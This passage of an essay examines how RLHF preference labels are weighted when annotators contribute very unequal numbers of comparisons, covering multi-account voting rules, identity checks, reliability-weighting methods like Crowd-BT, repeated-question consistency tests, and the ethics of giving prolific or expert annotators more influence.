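Wagman and Conitzer instead suppose that each vote after the first has a cost, such as the effort of opening another email account. Let c be that cost as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have some votes, their best rule gives A a winning probability of

½ + c · (votes for A − votes for B),

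kept between 0 and 1. An extra vote raises a side's chance by at most c, so it is never worth its cost. With c = 0.15, a lead of five votes to three wins 80% of the time, and in a large electorate the majority almost always wins. Unfortunately, this breaks down when people share the cost of extra votes. With c = 0.1 and voters split no more unevenly than two to one, the best rule that also withstands such groups picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

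Paid annotation fits this model badly. Developers pay for comparisons, so a second account can earn money, which makes its cost negative.

### Evidence from annotation and voting sites

Public data often show that a few accounts supply a large share of the labels, but seldom show whether several accounts belong to one person. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that about 20% of users supplied roughly 80% of the ratings in Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users rate notes that add context to posts. In a set of Chatbot Arena votes, *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) found that only 115 of 13,383 users had voted at least 25 times. Those 115 averaged 59 different prompts each, and the most active had 380.

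*3D Arena* (2025) reports on a site for comparing AI-generated 3D objects. The site had 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of eight votes per user, and only 3.7% of users voted more than 50 times. The paper takes this as a sign that no small group of "super voters" dominates, but given these figures, that 3.7% could have cast anywhere from about an eighth to about two thirds of the votes.

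Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. Arena tells users that "the more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes reduce noise, but extra votes from the same people don't make the voters more representative. Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), describes a correction for how often the site shows each pair of models but mentions none for how often each person votes. Outsiders can't easily make that correction, because the released votes that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyzes don't identify the voters. That paper treats every vote as coming from a separate user, though it notes that one person may have cast several.

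Companies have an interest in how their models rank. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred added votes could raise a model's position. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that voters could very accurately identify the site's anonymous models from their responses, which was reported to the site in 2024. These papers show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone has done it. A limit on votes per internet address would work like a cap, but someone with many addresses could get around it.

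The best recent measurements for paid work come from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people on Prolific to the records of 712,930 study submissions. Submissions were spread unevenly across people, with a Gini coefficient of 0.575, close to the 0.6 of the ten-annotator pool. However, a single study on Prolific can limit how often each person takes part.

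Chatbots could make it much easier to label more, but the study found little sign that people used them this way. ChatGPT contributed to the answers in only 1% of submissions, and people who submitted more per day did not use it on a larger share of their work. Twenty-one people made 64% of the assisted submissions. The participants were all experienced on Prolific and used ChatGPT at least weekly, so other groups may behave differently. In about 55% of the assisted submissions, people used ChatGPT for personal or subjective answers, such as preferences. If several annotators submit the same chatbot's choices, those choices gain extra weight, much as they would if one person had several accounts. The study did not measure duplicate accounts.

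### Checking that accounts belong to different people

The impossibility argument assumes that the developer cannot tell which accounts belong to the same person. If every account belongs to a different person, nobody can split their work across accounts, and equal-annotator weighting no longer rewards labeling more or opening more accounts. The remedy is therefore to check at sign-up that each person has only one account, though this has drawbacks.

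Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelancers who produce training data. They must submit identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under EU data protection law. The group called the identity checks invasive, said Scale AI repeated them without explanation, and objected to the tracking of keystrokes and mouse movements. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing when Popular AI (2026) reported on the dispute in early November.

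Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, does not ask them for identity documents. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) explains that the site fully trusts people whose email addresses are hard to obtain in bulk, such as World Health Organization addresses. The paper calls admitting only these people "very exclusive", so users can also vouch for one another. A fully trusted user who vouches for k accounts gives each of them 0.8/(5 + k) units of trust, where full trust is 1. One account would get 0.13, and a hundred would get 0.76 in total. Fake accounts can pass trust on to each other, but *Solidago* proves that one person's vouches can change the total trust in the system by at most four times that person's own trust.

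Tournesol also gives some weight to people without enough trust, up to a limit for each video. If trusted users have a total weight of 30 on a video, the extra weight for everyone else is at most 2 plus a tenth of 30, or 5. A thousand fake accounts together would then have no more weight than five trusted people. However, honest newcomers share the same 5 units, so the fake accounts take weight from them. Tournesol also counts private ratings half as much as public ones, which outsiders can audit.

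*Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a way to check that users are different people without learning who they are. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one digital credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The website sees only a pseudonym that works on that site. Nobody can use the same credential to register there twice, and neither the issuer nor other websites can trace what the person does. The paper argues that selfies, identity documents and puzzles meant to stop bots are often too intrusive or too easy for AI to get past.

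Such credentials would still exclude people who can't get one, and the paper warns about the power of the issuers. Several issuers would help with both problems, but a person could then get a credential from each and open several accounts. A credential also can't show whether its holder made the choices or copied them from a chatbot.

The privacy protection would also make it harder to weight annotators equally after merging data from two platforms, because it is designed to stop the platforms from finding out who appears in both.

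## Whether annotators should count equally, and weighting by reliability

A developer who knows that every account belongs to a different person, and who recorded what each person did, can choose any weights. Whether everyone should count the same or careful and knowledgeable annotators should count for more depends on what the annotators are there to do.

### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles for annotators. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide, and a designer who disagrees with an annotator can overrule them. Under the evidence model, annotators know something that the designers don't, either a fact, such as whether a drug dosage is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether it finds an expression offensive. Under the authority model,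 annotators settle a question as representatives of the public, in what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and the developer has a reason to follow their choice even while thinking it mistaken.

Coyne draws conclusions about how to choose annotators, check their work and combine their answers, but does not discuss annotators who make different numbers of comparisons. The last column of this table is therefore inference, except for giving priority to experts, which Coyne recommends.

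| Role | Coyne's advice on choosing and checking annotators | What follows for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Choose people who judge as the designers would, and test them against the designers' answers | Weight by accuracy; unequal counts matter little |
| Evidence about facts | Choose people with relevant expertise; agreement between annotators is a fair test | More weight for reliable and expert people |
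| Evidence about a community's views | Choose a representative pool, or people who know the community well; don't test by agreement | Equal weight per person, adjusted to the community's makeup |
| Authority | Choose people at random so that they represent the public; don't test by agreement | Equal weight per person |

The pooled likelihood is easiest to defend under the extension model. If all annotators reproduce the designers' judgment equally well and err independently, every comparison should get the same weight. Coyne places InstructGPT under this model because its team wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". A developer with that aim has little reason to mind if a few annotators made most of the comparisons, provided they were accurate.

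Under the authority model, it is hard to defend giving annotators more weight because they made more comparisons. The group is entitled to speak for the public only because it resembles the public, and unequal counts can remove that resemblance. This happened in the pool where annotators over 55 were half the members but had a fifth of the weight. But Coyne also argues that being an annotator is not enough to give someone authority. The group must be random or representative, and the developer must agree, at least implicitly, to be bound by it. Giving 40 hired contractors equal weight does not meet either condition.

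### How to compute reliability weights

Suppose several annotators judge each pair of responses, and one response in each pair really is better. With an answer key, the developer could count each person's mistakes. Without one, the usual method, which goes back to a 1979 paper by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, estimates the answers and the error rates together. A simplified version has four steps:

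1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as the provisional right answer.
2. For each annotator, calculate q_i, the fraction of their choices that match the provisional answers.
3. Hold the vote on each pair again, giving annotator i's vote the weight log(q_i / (1 − q_i)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The full method keeps a probability for each possible answer and estimates separate rates for different mistakes. The weight in step 3 comes from Bayes' rule. If annotators err independently, a vote from someone who is right with probability q_i multiplies the odds of that answer by q_i / (1 − q_i), and the weight is the natural log of this ratio. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. At 50% the weight is zero, and below 50% it is negative, so the vote counts for the opposite answer.

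A simpler rule needs no answer key. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) weights each vote by the annotator's average agreement with the others, corrected for chance. The paper explicitly assumes that people who agree more with others are more reliable.

These weights do not cancel the effect of comparison counts. If the developer applies them to each comparison in a pool, an annotator with 400 comparisons and 60% accuracy has a total weight of about 162, while one with 25 comparisons and 90% accuracy has about 55. To prevent this, the developer would also have to divide each comparison's weight by n_i.

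Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built reliability into the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives annotator i a quality η_i between 0 and 1 and assumes that

P(annotator i picks a over b) = η_i · σ(d) + (1 − η_i) · (1 − σ(d)),

where d is again the score gap. At η_i = 1 this is the ordinary model. At η_i = ½ the annotator's choices have no effect on the scores, and at η_i = 0 the method reads every choice backwards. The developer fits the scores while holding the qualities fixed, then the qualities while holding the scores fixed, and repeats.

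Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 judgments by 624 people about which of two texts was harder to read. It put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. They also capped each person at 40 judgments so that a few prolific annotators would not dominate, which suggests that they did not expect quality weights to prevent this. In simulations where annotators were right 67% of the time on average, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 80% to 87%. Where they were right only 33% of the time, it lowered accuracy from 17% to 11%, because it gave more weight to the people who were wrong. Accuracy rose to 90% when the researchers set the starting estimates of annotator quality from five pairs with known answers.

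Gains as small as the one on real texts are not unusual. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) concludes that weighting labels by estimated expertise can improve them, but that a plain majority vote is often hard to outperform.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) bring the 1979 method into language model training. They estimate each annotator's reliability and the likely right answer for every pair, discard pairs that look like ties, and train less strongly on pairs where the reliable annotators disagree. They applied this to MultiPref, which has 227 annotators. With DPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6% for a Llama model but fell from 78.2% to 77.1% for a Qwen model. The results with two other training methods were mostly positive, and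 a few were large.

These gains may not come from knowing who is reliable. The method also improved most results on HelpSteer2, a dataset without annotator identities, where Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in a list as a stand-in for the annotator. They argue that the positions reflect real differences in how people judged. Much of the gain may instead come from dropping contested pairs, since the share of pairs treated as ties in MultiPref rose from 12% to 29%. Arena-Hard relies on an automated judge with a single standard, so it cannot show whether the trained model serves people with unusual preferences any worse.

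The lowest reliability scores in MultiPref went mainly to people who had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A developer who used those scores as weights would penalize annotators for supplying little data.

Product users present another difficulty, because companies can rarely ask several people to judge the same private conversation. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose having a stronger model write one response and a weaker model the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response at rate μ, then user j picks it at rate

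½ + η_j (μ − ½),

where η_j is the user's attentiveness. With μ = 0.74, someone who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5, and someone who picks it half the time has zero. In tests with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by one to six percentage points. But a single reward model made all the attentive choices, so the simulated users had the same taste and the filter had no dissenters to remove. A real user who reads carefully and likes the weaker model's answers half the time would look like someone flipping a coin.

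### How a consistent minority loses its weight

All these methods treat an annotator's agreement with the others as a measure of accuracy. That works when there is a right answer, but when annotators want different things, the same calculation gives less weight to those in the minority.

Suppose ten careful annotators judge the same 100 pairs. In 50 pairs, one response contains a factual error, and all ten annotators pick the other. In the other 50, both responses are accurate, but one is brief and one is long. Seven annotators always prefer the long response, and three always prefer the brief one.

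The majority's choices become the provisional answers. The seven match all of them, while the three match the 50 factual answers and none of the other 50, so their estimated accuracy is 50%. Their weight is log(0.5/0.5), or zero, the same as someone answering by coin flip would get on average. Brief responses drop from 30% of the vote to zero, and the three annotators' correct factual judgments no longer count either. Weighting each vote by accuracy itself would instead leave brief responses with 18%.

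Unequal comparison counts can even make the method treat a majority of people as unreliable. This happens if we fit Crowd-BT to the pool of ten in which two busy annotators prefer A and eight occasional ones prefer B, leaving out the small penalty that Chen's team adds for numerical reasons. The team advises starting with every quality at 1, so the first fit of the scores is the pooled one, with A at 0.74. Given those scores, the best-fitting qualities are 1 for the two busy annotators and 0 for the other eight. In the next round, the method reverses the eight people's choices, so their 180 choices of B count as evidence for A. A now has 900 of the 1,000 comparisons, and its rate settles at 0.90.

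If the developer starts from equal-annotator weights instead, the same steps give B a rate of 0.90 and reverse the two busy annotators' choices. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so the starting weights determine which group is treated as reliable. The usual starting weights favor the annotators who labeled the most comparisons.

Real data support the objection. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers (people who answer without doing the task). In one, 123 people had rated the same 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 MTurk workers had answered 16 survey questions about their work. The filters often removed genuine annotators who disagreed with the rest. They did best when they removed fewer than 5% of people. Removing more moved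 the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did.

The filters failed partly because they are designed for spammers who answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers were indistinguishable from other annotators, and that those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A spammer whose repeated answer is also the most common one will often agree with the majority. The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the earlier checks may have mislabeled some people. It also concerns removing annotators, which is harsher than reducing their weight, though weights based on the same scores would presumably err in the same direction.

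### Repeated questions

A developer can measure reliability without comparing people with each other by asking the same person the same question twice. Let c be the fraction of repeated questions on which someone gives the same answer. If they choose their preferred response with probability q each time, independently, then c = q² + (1 − q)², and so

q = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2.

This q can replace agreement with the majority in the weight formula. In the example with brief and long answers, all ten annotators make the same choice whenever a comparison is repeated, so they get equal weight. An annotator who chooses at random agrees with their own earlier choices only about half the time and gets almost no weight.

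Annotators can disagree with each other and still be consistent with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed only modestly with each other, but when the same pair came back later in reversed order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Preferences may be less stable than similarity ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time, which corresponds to a q of 0.8. They made the same choice 74% of the time when their original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight.

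*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares repeating questions to see whether annotators answer consistently with checking their answers against an expert's. Repeated questions did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on data where people were nearly evenly split. That makes sense, since a careful annotator will often disagree with the expert on such questions. *ARTICLE* (2024) also recommends self-consistency for subjective tasks, because treating outliers as poor annotators can silence minority views.

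Someone who always picks the longer response without reading it will pass a consistency check based on repeated comparisons, and the spammers who stood out in Fleisig's data probably would too. Reversing the order of the responses does catch people who always click on the left. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeats also miss people who consistently apply a different meaning of "helpful" from the one the developer intended.

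Consistency weights also penalize mild preferences. A person who picks A 60% of the time gives the same answer twice only 52% of the time, however carefully they read. The pooled fit already multiplies each person's share by their decisiveness, which gives someone with mild preferences little influence, and a consistency weight reduces that influence further.

The test also needs a lot of data from each person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At those rates, an annotator must judge roughly 190 to 400 items before the developer can estimate their consistency well. Someone with 25 comparisons would supply one or two repeats. Cai and Li note that a company cannot control what product users ask or make them judge the same answers again, so these users may supply no repeats.

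### The 18.6% figure

The appendix by Ghafouri's team complicates the result mentioned earlier, that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority judgments of harmfulness.

For the filter, the researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. They did not use repeated questions. A person who rates every privacy request 80 out of 100 counts as consistent, while one who rates harmless privacy requests 10 and dangerous ones 90 may count as inconsistent despite paying closer attention. The filter may therefore partly select people who judge requests by topic.

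They then simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority's judgment on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% could be the 17 changes out of about 91 prompts, or all 28 changes out of 150. In the second case, keeping only the consistent annotators changed the judgment on about 11% of prompts. Either way, the filter dropped half the annotators, and dropping a random half would probably have changed some close cases too.

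The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so giving more consistent annotators more weight would make the model stricter. It might not noticeably favor any demographic group, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weights would improve a reward model.

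### Information, effort and experience

Even without reliability scores, someone could argue for giving more weight to annotators who label more, because they supply more information, work harder, and may have become better judges with practice.

The argument from information is sound when annotators are measuring the same thing. When they differ, the standard errors calculated earlier support nearly equal weights. Even on factual questions, extra comparisons from one annotator help less than they seem to if all 400 of them reflect the same mistaken belief.

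Annotators deserve a reward for their effort, but they can be paid for it without getting more say over how a chatbot treats other people. The number of comparisons is also a poor measure of effort, since an annotator can raise it by working faster and less carefully.

The argument from experience is the strongest of the three because a developer can test it. If annotators who have made many comparisons are more accurate on pairs with known answers, they should get more weight on similar pairs. The weight should depend on their measured accuracy, not on how many comparisons they made, since some people label a lot without improving. Practice may also teach annotators what the company wants, which is useful under the extension model but makes them less representative of the public.

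Experts also disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, close to the 73% among InstructGPT's annotators, though the tasks were different. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. A developer who gave experts more weight would still have to choose between them when they disagreed, particularly on matters of taste.

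### Paid hours and the people affected

The main ethical argument against weighting annotators by their number of comparisons is that working more hours doesn't entitle anyone to more influence over the answers strangers receive. An annotator may work more hours for reasons that don't justify that influence, such as needing the money, having no other job that week or living in a convenient time zone.

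A skeptic can reply that equal weights are just as arbitrary, since signing up gives nobody a mandate either. That is partly right, because equal weighting removes one arbitrary source of influence but leaves another, who joins the pool. Most of the people a model affects never compare any responses, and some never use the model. A developer who wants to represent them also needs a representative pool or the population weights described earlier.

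Some people arguably should count for more because a decision affects them more or because they know more about its effects. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests that tests on subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech could give annotators from minority groups higher quality scores. Coyne argues that people in a particular situation are often the only ones who can foresee certain harms, which is a reason to seek a wide range of annotators and not just a proportional sample. These arguments support unequal weights, but not weights based on how much someone labeled.

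Companies also have a legitimate say. Coyne thinks a developer may decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, and that making such decisions itself makes clear who is responsible for them. A company that does this should not describe the result as the public's preference. Coyne warns that a developer who claims to defer to annotators while keeping control can appear to shift blame for harm onto them.

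Since different questions call for different roles, Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for them. This would solve the problem in the example with ten annotators. If the developer estimated reliability only on the 50 factual pairs, all ten would have full weight there. On the other 50, each annotator would have one vote, and brief responses would keep their 30%.

Someone still has to decide which questions are factual. Coyne gives the example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Although the election had a winner, Coyne assigns this choice to the authority model because it raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so annotators would get equal votes. A developer who treated the choice as a matter of factual accuracy would instead weight annotators by reliability.
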